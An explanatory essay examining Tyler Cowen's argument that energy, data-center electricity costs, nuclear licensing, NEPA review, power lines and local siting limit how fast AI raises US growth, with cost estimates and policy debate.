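# Tyler Cowen on energy, data centers and permitting as limits on AI

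## What does Cowen mean by a bottleneck, and where does energy come in his account of AI?

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who argues that AI will change the economy a great deal, but slowly. According to his website, he holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and heads the Mercatus Center, a policy research institute on its campus. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. After about ten years at The New York Times, he joined Bloomberg as a staff columnist in 2016 and stayed about eight years. In April 2025 he moved his column to The Free Press, an online news and opinion start-up. One reason he gave in *Why I'm Joining The Free Press* (2025) was that he expected AI programs would soon write better columns than most of those in the top mainstream outlets, so readers would come for a particular person's voice.

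Cowen thinks energy is one of the things that will slow AI down. AI models run in data centers, buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity. A gigawatt is a unit of power, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour is a unit of energy, and one gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours. Interconnection is the process a power plant or large customer must complete before joining the grid, including studies, approvals and installing equipment. Permitting is the broader process of getting federal, state and local approval to build. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors.

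A bottleneck is a scarce input or step that holds back output even when everything else improves. An economy has many bottlenecks at once. The binding constraint is the only one that would raise output now if it were eased.

In an invented example (not Cowen's), a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 60 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6, the other 40 don't change, and the project takes 46 days. With infinitely fast AI, it would still take 40. Going from ten times faster to infinitely fast therefore saves 6 days, while halving the time spent on work AI can't speed up would save 20.

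### The argument for a slow take-off

Economists and AI researchers use "take-off" for the period in which AI changes the economy, and they disagree about whether it will last years or decades. Cowen makes his fullest case that it will last decades in a blog post of 3 February 2025, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*.

Cowen starts from the cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen observed in the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same half hour as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive. Sectors with slow productivity growth therefore take a growing share of spending. Cowen adds that these sectors already make up a big part of the US economy, that government runs or subsidizes many of them, and that they will be slow to adopt AI or to use it well.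 When an AI specialist doubted this, he recommended sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting. As AI improves, the sectors with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the total, so their gains add less to measured growth.

Cowen next turns to human bottlenecks. If AI produces good drug ideas at ten times the present rate, the limit becomes the rate at which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. He takes a more extreme version from the O-Ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen says that the worst performer sets the level for the whole team, and that the worst performer will soon be the human. (In Kremer's own version, the qualities of the steps multiply, so four perfect steps and one done at 60% give 60%, and only improving the fifth step can raise the result.) Cowen supports this with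 the modest link between IQ and wages, which he reads as a sign that adding intelligence to a system does not raise its output dramatically.

Cowen's remaining points are more about evidence than mechanism. New technologies have usually spread more slowly than sophisticated observers expected, and electricity arguably took up to forty years. US growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous changes, and he admits he cannot model why. Investors are not pricing in a rapid transformation. He doubts that the standard growth models can settle the matter, since AI is partly extra labor, partly extra capital and partly neither. He also says that none of this comes from pessimism about the AI models themselves. He expected rapid progress in what AI can do, so that progress is not evidence against his view in late 2026.

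After describing regulatory obstacles in the post, Cowen notes that bottlenecks need not be regulatory, and mentions slow adopters, workers who hate AI and "energy constraints". He doesn't elaborate on the energy constraints, and otherwise mentions electricity only as a historical example of a technology that took forty years to spread.

### How much weight he puts on energy

Cowen had said more a few months earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded at a 2024 conference and published in January 2025. There he treats the cost disease as one case of a more general pattern. He argues that if one of five factors of production, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. Patel asked why billions of extra smart and conscientious workers would make so little difference. Cowen named regulation first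 and then said, "Another huge one is energy usage." He doubted that the United States was good at expanding its energy supply. He had seen encouraging signs in nuclear power but thought new plants could take ten years or more, and would even then supply only a small fraction of what Patel's scenario needed.

But a few minutes later, Patel asked Cowen what the specific bottlenecks were, and he answered "Humans", pointing to the audience. He expected them to resist once AI began to change the world they had raised their children for.

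In July 2025 Cowen gave The Economist a short version of the argument, which he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. He said that the stronger the AI, the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind. Energy comes first in his list of those factors, followed by human stupidity, regulation, data and sluggish institutions, but he introduces each with "it could be" and does not rank them.

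By 2026 Cowen's emphasis was on people. He gave a keynote in New York on 21 May at a summit held by Sana, an AI company. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the video description, which gives "human bottlenecks" as the reason for his forecast that US growth will rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he estimated in the speech that 40% to 50% of US output (government, higher education, healthcare, nonprofits) will be very slow to adjust. The report does not discuss energy.

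Energy does come up in a podcast interview from the same year, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. Asked whether the economy could reach hundreds of trillions of dollars within a decade, Cowen said this was not really possible, "just the energy constraint for one thing". World output is a little over $100 trillion, and tripling it in ten years would take growth of nearly 12% a year.

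Cowen made both of his stronger remarks on energy, to Patel and to Sana, in response to a question about explosive growth. When he explains his own forecast, he talks about universities, hospitals and government offices. This suggests he thinks energy would prevent an economy from growing at 10% or 20% a year, but that US growth will never get close enough to those rates to reach that limit. His September 2024 column on energy prices discusses electricity in more detail, but he never calls energy the main limit in his general account of AI.

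### What half a point of growth amounts to

In the February 2025 post, Cowen calls his estimate of half a percentage point of extra annual growth "very much a guess". Over 30 years, growing at 2.5% a year instead of 2% would make an economy about 16% larger (2.10 times its starting size instead of 1.81). Lichtenberg reports Cowen saying that the extra growth would be enough to bring the US national debt, then $39 trillion, to a manageable level.

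Sixteen percent is useful, but it seems small beside his claim that the same half-point will "transform the entire world" over 30 or 40 years. In the Sana interview, he answers that growth statistics handle new things badly. A cure for pancreatic cancer, for example, takes the price of a cure from infinity to a finite sum, and nobody knows how to include that in a growth rate. He may well be right, but this also makes his forecast harder to test, since the growth figures could be similar whether the world is transformed or barely changes.

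Cowen supports the number with one precedent, the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He concedes that AI is far better than the software of that time, but argues that human adoption, not the quality of the AI, sets the pace.

Slow growth in half of the economy is not enough to produce Cowen's figure. If half of output keeps growing at 2% and the whole grows at 2.5%, the other half must be growing at only 3%. If the fast half grew at 10%, total growth would start at 6%. The cost disease would then lower it if buyers spent a shrinking share of their money on the fast sectors' goods as those goods got cheaper, but with the fast share at a fifth, total growth would still be 3.6%. So Cowen's figure requires the supposedly fast sectors to grow slowly too. He believes they will. He told Sana that few parts of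 the economy are free of bottlenecks, that coding is the obvious exception, and that call centers will largely automate within ten years but are too small to matter much. This is a separate claim from the one about faculty senates, and he has given less evidence for it.

Other economists who reject explosive growth have made estimates both above and below Cowen's. Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in a model by the growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040. Cowen's guess of an extra half-point of growth a year, starting in 2026, would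 make output about 7% higher by then, while growth of 4.5% a year would make it about 40% higher.

### Can capable AI clear its own bottlenecks?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running commentary on AI, responded to the Patel interview and called Cowen's growth estimate well outside the reasonable range. He accused Cowen of treating the demand for intelligence as fixed, much as people who fear that immigrants take jobs treat the amount of work as fixed. He also argued that Cowen's own expectations about AI, taken one at a time, already imply more than half a point of growth, and that the estimate makes sense only if AI stops improving not far above its level at the time. He accepted energy as a plausible bottleneck but observed that an economy must grow a lot before reaching it. Cowen could agree with this if he uses energy to argue against 20% growth rather than to explain why he expects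 2.5%.

Coey adds a mechanism that Cowen's account mostly leaves out. When one task holds up everything else, solving it becomes very valuable, so inventors (human or artificial) turn to it. The 40 untouched days in the example would then shrink.

The Sana interviewer put a short form of this to Cowen, asking whether AIs couldn't solve their own bottlenecks. He replied that they could try to take humans out of the loop altogether, and that this would happen in some sectors but not in most of the economy for 20 or 30 years. That argument is thin. Cowen could take a better one from Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, even though he told Patel that he finds Jones's population-based model of growth too dependent on a single factor. Jones describes production as a chain of weak links and argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of them. Fixing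 the weakest link works, but the next-weakest then limits production. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as summarized by the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy, automating more tasks can also spread capital thin. On this view, Coey's inventors do clear one bottleneck after another, but the large gains still arrive late.

Power plants and permits are a good test because they involve both work that AI can speed up and work that it can't. AI can help design a plant, run the grid studies for interconnection and draft an environmental review, but people must still make the transformers and pour the concrete. Cowen assumes that there are no general-purpose humanoid robots, so people do most physical work. If that assumption is wrong, much of his reply is wrong too.

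The effect of permits is harder to predict. Patel suggested that AI would write the best report the FDA had ever seen, and Cowen answered that the clinical trials and the regulation would still remain. Similarly, an official has to accept even a flawless NEPA review, and opponents can use AI to write their objections. Cowen compares the problem to clean water in sub-Saharan Africa, which most of the region still lacks although the knowledge needed to supply it is not scarce. He also expects resentment of AI to grow as the systems get smarter, which would make consent harder to win just when the electricity was most needed, and he notes that people in most countries already distrust nuclear power. But unlike an engineering limit, a permit rule can be changed by law. A legislature that wanted the growth badly enough could do so in one session, and the more AI is worth, the more money there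 will be to lobby for the change.

Energy can explain only part of Cowen's forecast because the forecast covers such a long period. Cowen told Patel that new reactors might take ten years or more, which is a long wait for a company building data centers now. But his half-point forecast is meant to hold for 30 or 40 years, and even a slow country could build many power plants in that time. For the later decades, he has to rely on hospitals and universities as the bottlenecks.

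## What does Cowen expect electricity prices to do to AI?

Cowen expects electricity to become expensive for AI companies and stay fairly cheap for households. He made this forecast in a 2024 Bloomberg column, *AI culture will be weirder than you can imagine*, which is mostly about art. He has written little else about the price of AI's electricity.

### Two futures for AI

The two futures in Cowen's column depend on the cost of energy. In the "AI Future With Slack", energy is cheap and nobody has to justify each use of an AI. In September 2024, an extra question to his chatbot already cost Cowen nothing, so he used it for jokes and passing obsessions as well as for history and economics. If this lasts, he thinks people will leave their AIs running with a loose instruction, such as to take inspiration from the hippies of the 1960s, and the AIs will write and sing for each other. Most of this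 work would probably bore humans, much as whale songs do, but there would be a great deal of it and some would sell.

In the "AI Future Without Slack", each use of AI costs a noticeable amount of money. Cowen expects more institutions to adopt AI, which will force AI companies to invest in more computing power. He also expects these companies to use up their venture capital and have to make a profit. Finally, he expects AI and global economic growth to increase demand for energy and raise its price.

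He thinks the kind of culture the world produces could then depend on the price of electricity. Video takes much more computing than text, so expensive energy would mean fewer films and more poetry. It would also favor popular work, because the AIs' output would have to pay the bills. Cheap energy would leave more room for the avant-garde.

Most of this argument is about the price of AI rather than the price of energy. A company that has spent its investors' money must charge for its product even if its electricity is free. Cowen lists some things that could change energy costs (fusion, batteries, regulation), but he leaves out how much electricity each answer takes. If that amount halves while the price of electricity doubles, the electricity for each answer still costs the same.

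Cowen declines to make specific predictions, with one exception. He expects energy to stay "relatively cheap for households (that is, voters)", while businesses that run AIs come to pay comparatively high prices for it. He gives no date or figure. His only argument is the parenthetical point that households vote, so politicians will protect them.

### What Altman told Cowen

Cowen discussed energy again on 17 October 2025, when he interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for his podcast, Conversations with Tyler. The notes to the episode, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, include the phrase "why energy is the binding constraint to chip-building". In the transcript, Altman makes this claim, not Cowen.

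Cowen asked Altman why we don't just make more GPUs (the chips that run AI models). Altman answered, "Because we need to make more electrons." When Cowen asked what was stopping that and what the ultimate binding constraint was, Altman said only that they were working on it really hard. Cowen then asked which one thing Altman would want more of to get more computing power, and Altman again said electrons. His claim was about computing power in general, and he never explained what was limiting the electricity supply. He also had an interest in the answer, since OpenAI was trying to get a lot of infrastructure built.

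Cowen neither agreed nor disagreed. He asked about short-term solutions, and Altman named natural gas and said fusion and solar would dominate in the long term. Cowen wondered whether people would reject fusion because of the word "nuclear". Altman thought they might if fusion cost the same as gas, but would adopt it very fast at a tenth of the price.

Cowen then asked whether superintelligence might turn out not to need much computing power, in which case OpenAI's investment would be a bet against progress. Altman replied that people will always want more computing if it gets cheaper, just as they do with energy. Later, in a question about food prices, Cowen said that energy "might be a bit more expensive" in the short run, which is a much milder claim than Altman's.

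In his 2026 interview with Sana, Cowen talked about energy mainly as a source of jobs. He said AI will need "a lot more energy, a lot more compute", and that the energy sector will need people to provide it. He imagined Manhattan consultants and law partners who now earn $2 million a year moving to Houston to work for an energy company for $350,000.

### What happens if the price of power doubles

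Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. For a 200-megawatt campus, he estimates $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Scaled up to 1 gigawatt, that is $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for the facility and power infrastructure.

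Suppose the owner writes off the equipment over five years and the rest over twenty, and runs the campus at full load all year. With electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, the yearly costs in billions of dollars are as follows.

| | Power at $60 | Power at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Facility and power infrastructure | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Electricity (8.76 terawatt-hours) | 0.53 | 1.05 |
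| Total | 6.78 | 7.30 |

Doubling the price of power therefore raises the yearly cost by about 8%. The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. The increase is 11% if the equipment lasts eight years instead of five, and about 6% if the owner pays 8% a year to finance the campus. Electricity would have to cost about $710 per megawatt-hour, twelve times the assumed price, to cost as much as everything else in the table combined.

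Delay costs much more. A finished campus that sits idle for a month loses about $0.52 billion in write-offs, roughly what the doubled price would cost over a year. A company can avoid some of this loss by buying its chips later, but then it also earns its revenue later. AI companies should therefore be willing to pay well above the normal price to get power a few months sooner.

This is consistent with Altman's answer, since he asked for more electricity and didn't mention its price. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise thinks access to reliable power, transmission and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to where data centers need it.

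The calculation counts against Cowen's claim about culture. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus holds about 1,170 racks of chips. Over five years of constant use, the equipment costs about $109 per rack per hour, and the electricity costs about $10. Doubling the price of electricity would add another $10, which is unlikely to make many people switch from making films to writing poems. It would also raise the computing cost of both by the same percentage. People would make less video if they had to start paying for computing that used to be free, but most of that money would go toward chips.

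A shortage of electricity could still bring about the future without slack. It would limit how many data centers could operate, and customers would bid up the price of computing time. Cowen's conclusion would then be right, though the cost of electricity would be a small part of the reason.

The price of electricity matters more when a company has already bought its chips and some of them are idle, because electricity is then most of the added cost of using them. This is close to the casual use Cowen describes. But electricity for a whole rack costs $10 an hour, and the rack serves many people at once, so one more joke costs very little.

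### Have household bills stayed low?

So far, Cowen's forecast has been more accurate about politics than about prices. In *Data centers & electricity*, Masley reports that average household electricity prices have risen 35% since 2020, mostly because of general inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices were back at their 2017 level. Masley concludes that, as of 2025, data centers had not raised national prices, although they had raised costs in some places, such as northern Virginia.

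The picture in 2026 is worse. According to Phenomenal World (2026), household bills are at historic highs, one household in six is behind on its payments, and utilities requested a record $31 billion of rate increases in 2025. (Bills can set a record in dollars without setting one after inflation, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Masley.)

Data centers are only one cause of the increase. A Columbia University white paper, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, also lists replacing and strengthening the grid, extreme weather and wildfires, and swings in natural gas prices. MishTalk's *Electricity Costs Are Soaring and AI Will Make Matters Worse* quotes New York Times reporting that attributes most of the national increase to maintenance and weather-proofing. Slow Boring points out that bills rose unusually fast in Maine, which has few data centers, and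 unusually slowly in Virginia, which has many.

Data centers can even make electricity cheaper. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, since poles and wires cost about the same however much power they carry, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found each doubling of data-center capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered average retail prices by 3.5%.

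That only works while the grid has spare capacity. Streetwise Professor argues that the US has none left, and that more demand will now raise prices sharply. The best evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid for Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The price in PJM's auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day.

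An increase of that size adds about $11 a month to the bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month at a steady rate. It adds about $110 million a year for the 1-gigawatt campus, or 1.6% of the yearly cost in the table.

Data centers are responsible for a large part of the PJM increase. Boushey, in *Data Burdens*, puts their share of PJM's capacity costs at $9.3 billion. Bills in Washington, DC, rose by $21 a month, and Boushey attributes about half of that to data centers. MishTalk quotes reporting that the typical Ohio household pays at least $15 a month more because of data centers. Ohio, Washington and Virginia are all in PJM, so data centers in Virginia can raise bills in the other two. This weakens the comparison between Maine and Virginia, because a state's bills don't include all the costs its data centers impose.

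The effect on bills may well grow. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Krugman's *AI Is Power-Hungry* cites a Department of Energy forecast that the share could reach 12%. In a model by the economists Kay, Reaser and Taylor, even a moderate data center build-out raises wholesale electricity prices by 20%. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover the cost of the wires.

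### Who pays for AI's electricity?

Politicians have responded to higher bills much as Cowen expected. In January 2026 President Trump called for an emergency power auction to make technology companies pay for the new electricity their data centers need. Bloomberg's *Trump Wants Tech Giants to Pay for Power. They’d Love To* (2026) reported that the companies were more than happy to pay and already were. "They have no shortage of money," said Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. Their willingness makes sense if even doubling the price of electricity adds only 8% to their costs.

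In March seven AI companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Their main promises were to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require and to "bring, build, or buy" the new generation they need (quoted in Climateer Invest, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar promise in February, and had also offered to cover the effect of its demand on other customers' prices until new power plants were running (Willison, *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*).

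Some voters want to stop data centers altogether, and New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

Krugman holds nearly the opposite view, that US electricity pricing effectively subsidizes AI because regulated utilities pass part of the cost of serving data centers on to their other customers. The rise in household bills in PJM supports him. Cowen could reply that the subsidy is now producing the backlash he predicted, but politicians acted only after voters' bills had risen.

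It's also hard to protect households completely. Brookings' *Boom or bust* recommends separate rates and upfront payments for data centers. These can stop a utility from charging households for a new substation that serves one campus, or for equipment left unused if the AI boom ends. But data centers would still raise the price in an auction like PJM's, where everyone pays more when demand goes up. PJM's independent watchdog therefore wants data centers to bring their own generation. Anthropic's offer would also deal with the problem, but someone would have to estimate what the price would have been without its data centers, and that estimate would be easy to dispute.

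AI companies have enough money to pay for new power plants, but also to outbid everyone else for existing ones. Slow Boring warns that most people could therefore experience AI mainly as a higher cost of living. The risk is greatest until new plants are built, which takes years.

If Cowen's forecast means that households will pay less for electricity than AI companies do, it hasn't come true. American households have long paid more per kilowatt-hour than large industrial customers, partly because delivering power to many small buildings costs more than delivering it to one big one. A weaker reading is that AI companies' costs will rise faster than households' bills. That could still happen if the companies keep their promises to pay for new plants and grid upgrades as well as electricity.

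## What does Cowen want done about nuclear power, the grid and permits?

Cowen wants the United States to build more nuclear power and more infrastructure, and he thinks excessive regulation is one reason it doesn't. He has said much less about which rules to change, and he doesn't seem to have published a detailed proposal on environmental review, reactor licensing, power lines or where data centers may go, although all four became national debates while he was writing about AI.

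Cowen set out his general position, "State Capacity Libertarianism", in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (1 January 2020). He argues that markets need a capable government, though not necessarily a large one. He blames many American failures on too much regulation and many others on a government that can't do what it sets out to do. He says people who share his view tend to favor infrastructure and nuclear power, and that nuclear power "requires state support!" He also admits that they are more likely than other libertarians to make mistakes such as backing a high-speed railway from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

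In his April 2021 Bloomberg column *We Need Green Energy. We Don’t Need Green Jobs*, Cowen argued that green energy should be cheap and employ almost nobody, because high labor costs would put off voters and poorer countries. He thought progress might come from government support for research and a tolerable climate for innovation. That November, in another Bloomberg column, *Nuclear Fusion Is Close Enough to Start Dreaming*, he imagined what abundant clean energy would make possible, including more supercomputing, and expected countries with good infrastructure planning to gain the most. He proposed no change to permits in either column.

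Cowen came closer to a recommendation in March 2025, when he interviewed the journalist Ezra Klein about *Abundance*, Klein's book with Derek Thompson on why America builds so little. In Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Ezra Klein* (2025), Cowen praised the book and said he had tried to push Klein from a libertarian point of view, so not all of his questions reflect his own opinion. But in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), he argued at length that the federal government should lay people off as an early step in preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do). He would move staff to wherever AI creates a queue: "when you have bottlenecks, throw labor at them".

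Cowen's example of a queue was the one at the FDA. Klein applied the point to energy, arguing that if AI finds better ways to make power, the government's ability to issue permits matters more. Cowen's rule would then mean more staff at the NRC and the agencies that do environmental reviews, although he didn't say so.

Klein objected that the Trump administration was firing people before any AI could replace them. He said it had dismissed nuclear safety staff without realizing it, then tried desperately to get them back. Cowen accepted that some of the disruption would hurt, and expected later administrations to sort it out over 8 to 12 years. That is a long wait for a power company that needs a permit now, even if it may be tolerable for an aid agency.

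### Does nuclear power need the state?

Cowen's remark about state support puzzled the economist John Cochrane, who thought nuclear power needed only clear safety rules that didn't give everyone an excuse to stop a project. A few days later, Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *State support for nuclear power* (2020) that he mainly meant the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The Price-Anderson Act limits what a nuclear accident can cost the owner of a reactor. The industry as a whole pays the first $12.6 billion or so of claims (the 2011 figure), and Congress would have to cover the rest by charging the industry more or using public money. All claims go to a single federal court, and victims can't seek punitive damages. In exchange, companies can't avoid paying by arguing that the accident wasn't their fault. Cowen thinks the American nuclear industry would probably have shut down without this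 protection, because Americans have become more litigious and more afraid of risk.

In *State support for nuclear power*, Cochrane (2020) largely agreed. He had assumed that Cowen wanted huge subsidies, and he accepted that a nuclear industry needs some protection from unreasonable lawsuits. But he disagreed with Cowen's suggestion that no free-market level of liability exists. He pointed out that airlines and drug companies pay for the damage they do, and he saw no reason why nuclear companies couldn't.

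The one form of support that Cowen described in detail was an existing law, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. The law may have kept old reactors open, but it hasn't been enough to get many new ones built.

Reactor licensing has changed more. A company can ask the NRC for a construction permit and later for an operating license, or apply for both together. In May 2025 President Trump issued executive orders that aim to quadruple US nuclear capacity by mid-century. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump administration is reshaping nuclear oversight*, the orders call for faster licensing, and the administration gave the Departments of Energy and Defense more authority to approve some projects outside the usual NRC process. In October 2025 the administration made an $80 billion agreement with Westinghouse to build large reactors.

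Congress created the NRC in 1974 because the agency that regulated nuclear power had also been promoting it. That is still an argument against going around the NRC, since the Department of Energy is in a similar position today. The NRC may also be better than its reputation. Amy Roma, a nuclear lawyer, told the Center on Global Energy Policy that the agency's culture is slow to change, but that it does a really good job once it is reviewing a specific application.

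TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, applied in 2024 to build a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming. The NRC has since granted the construction permit, but the plant is not due until around 2031. A 1-gigawatt AI campus would need three plants of that size. Quadrupling US nuclear capacity would take about 870 of them, or one every ten days until 2050, though the government expects much of the new capacity to come from larger reactors.

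The economics blogger Noah Smith argues that new reactors are slow and expensive to build even when they have their permits. The NRC licensed the two newest reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant in 2012, for example, but they didn't begin commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Faster licensing wouldn't have shortened their construction after 2012. The two reactors cost around $35 billion and produce 2.2 gigawatts.

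An AI company could probably afford such a plant. If financing costs 8% a year over 40 years, and fuel and staff cost $30 per megawatt-hour, Vogtle's electricity costs nearly $200 per megawatt-hour. Paying that instead of $60 would raise the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt campus by about 18%. But a company that ordered a reactor today might replace its chips twice before the reactor produced any power. The best case for new nuclear power therefore rests on AI's needs in the late 2030s.

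In a late 2023 interview with Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Cowen said he was optimistic about new nuclear designs for the world, especially Africa and South Asia, but unsure about the United States, where voters might not want them. He didn't expect ever to see a new reactor in Fairfax County, Virginia. He was also optimistic about fusion, partly because it was attracting so many smart young people, but he was very uncertain about the timing. He gave advanced geothermal power only a 20% chance if the other technologies succeeded, because they might outcompete it. He wanted to put solar power from space on hold, since a system that beams energy to Earth could also be a weapon.

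### Environmental review and the courts

Liscow (2025) explains in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* that NEPA applies to a project that is on federal land or water, needs a federal regulator's approval or uses federal money. It therefore covers a power line across a national forest but may not cover a data center on private land. There are three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers types of project that rarely do much harm. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects will be significant, and an environmental impact statement is a full study of them.

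An agency can approve a project even if its review finds serious harm, so opponents go to court over whether the review was thorough enough. If a judge finds a gap, the agency may have to redo part of the review while the project waits. Agencies therefore have a reason to study everything an opponent might later bring up.

Conversable Economist's *Re interpreting US law for environmental permitting* (2025) traces NEPA's broad reach in practice to 1977, when President Carter gave a White House council the authority to interpret the law. The text covers major federal actions with significant effects, but the council's interpretation extended it to almost any action with even an arguable effect.

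Both the White House and the Supreme Court narrowed NEPA in 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the council's rules. Conversable Economist's *Permitting reform the Supreme Court weighs in* (2025) describes the Court's May decision on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway didn't have to study the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage, and that judges should generally defer to an agency's decision about how much to study.

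The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would go further. Washington Examiner's *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms* (2026) presents it as a way to get power to AI sooner. The bill would limit reviews to effects that the project itself causes. People could sue only if they had taken part in the review, and only within 150 days. Plaintiffs now generally have six years and must show that the project harms them, so C3 News Mag, which supports the bill, exaggerates when it complains that anyone can sue at any time. Cutting the deadline from six years to 150 days would make it much easier to borrow money for a new plant, because lenders would know sooner that the approval was safe.

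Senators from both parties announced a deal on the Senate's own permitting bill on 30 September 2026. Daly (2026), in *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*, reported that it would significantly change NEPA and make data centers pay for the extra electricity they use. Senators put off the vote until after the midterm elections. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November, as Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*. By 21 November it was with the House, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by the public-lands group More Than Just Parks.

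Environmentalists are divided over the Senate bill, with clean energy advocates calling the changes crucial for replacing fossil fuels and others skeptical (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*). Indigenous groups asked senators to vote no, saying the bill would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes about projects that affect them. Their concern is the best argument for keeping review strong, because a new power plant may benefit millions of people a little while badly harming a few who don't have the numbers to win a vote.

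Klein, who wants to build more, told Cowen that this was the objection to *Abundance* that troubled him most. But he pointed out that the people who turn up to object are unrepresentative, because a meeting about a new apartment building draws people who already live on the block and not those who would have moved in.

Liscow, a law professor, proposes a compromise in which agencies would consult more people, and earlier, while the plan can still change. Judges would then be much less willing to interfere with the result. Conversable Economist's *Better permitting and more building possible* (2025) notes that this restraint would apply whether a judge was asked to stop a project or to let it go ahead.

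Liscow's plan would weaken court review, which could turn public consultation into a formality, because the threat of a lawsuit is one reason agencies listen to the public. Deference to agencies also helps an administration that wants to block projects. Democrats worried about this in the Senate bill because the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop large wind projects, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wanted to know how the bill would prevent that.

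NEPA reform also might not speed projects up very much. Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, deny that federal reviews and permits cause most delays, or that opponents routinely use environmental lawsuits to obstruct new infrastructure. The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* (2026) raises similar doubts about Klein and Thompson's treatment of NEPA. A shorter federal review won't help a project that would still be waiting for a state permit, a loan or a grid connection.

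Cowen doesn't seem to have taken a position on the SPEED Act, the Senate bill or Liscow's plan. Liscow's plan looks closest to the views in Cowen's 2020 post, because it would reduce lawsuits but also depend on agencies doing their work well.

### Power lines

A long power line usually needs approval from every state it crosses. Suppose a line crosses four states, and each has an 80% chance of approving it. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all four approve it is 41%. A state in the middle has a good reason to refuse, since it gets the towers but may get none of the electricity.

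A federal commission approves the whole route of an interstate gas pipeline, and the developer can then force landowners to sell access to their land. For power lines, the same commission can overrule a state only in limited circumstances. Congress could give it the same authority over power lines, but states and landowners would lose a veto they value.

This reform could also replace one delay with another. NEPA applies to anything that needs a federal regulator's approval, so if the decision moved to Washington, some lines that now avoid a federal environmental review would need one. The approval process for power lines would therefore have to be reformed together with NEPA. Cowen told Patel that America is bad at expanding its energy supply, but he doesn't appear to have said who should approve power lines.

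### Who should decide where a data center goes?

In 2026 local opposition became a serious obstacle to data centers. Polls found that about 70% of Americans opposed building one nearby. New York imposed its one-year moratorium on the largest ones. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had spent years attracting data centers, announced a pause on new permits. Waldman (2026), in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*, reports that the pause will last until state regulators have studied the effects on the grid, the water supply and local communities. Schrager (2026), in *Expect more data center moratoriums — and slower growth*, expects other places to follow.

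None of the federal bills would necessarily change this, because local governments regulate land use. A company that wants to build a data center often has to get the site rezoned, which means public hearings and a vote by local politicians.

In a conversation with Cowen, Klein distinguished between obstacles that people want and obstacles that build up because nobody has the power to remove them. His example of the second kind was a public toilet in San Francisco with an estimated cost of $1.7 million. Residents were furious when they learned the price, since none of them had asked for the process that made it so expensive. Much of the paperwork under NEPA may be like this. But local rules such as a moratorium are harder to reform when most voters support them, because a politician who removes them may lose the next election.

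Cowen asked Klein whether abundance was mainly an elite view that would succeed only to the extent that voters didn't rule directly. Klein thought that was always a little bit true, but the polls on data centers make it look truer than that.

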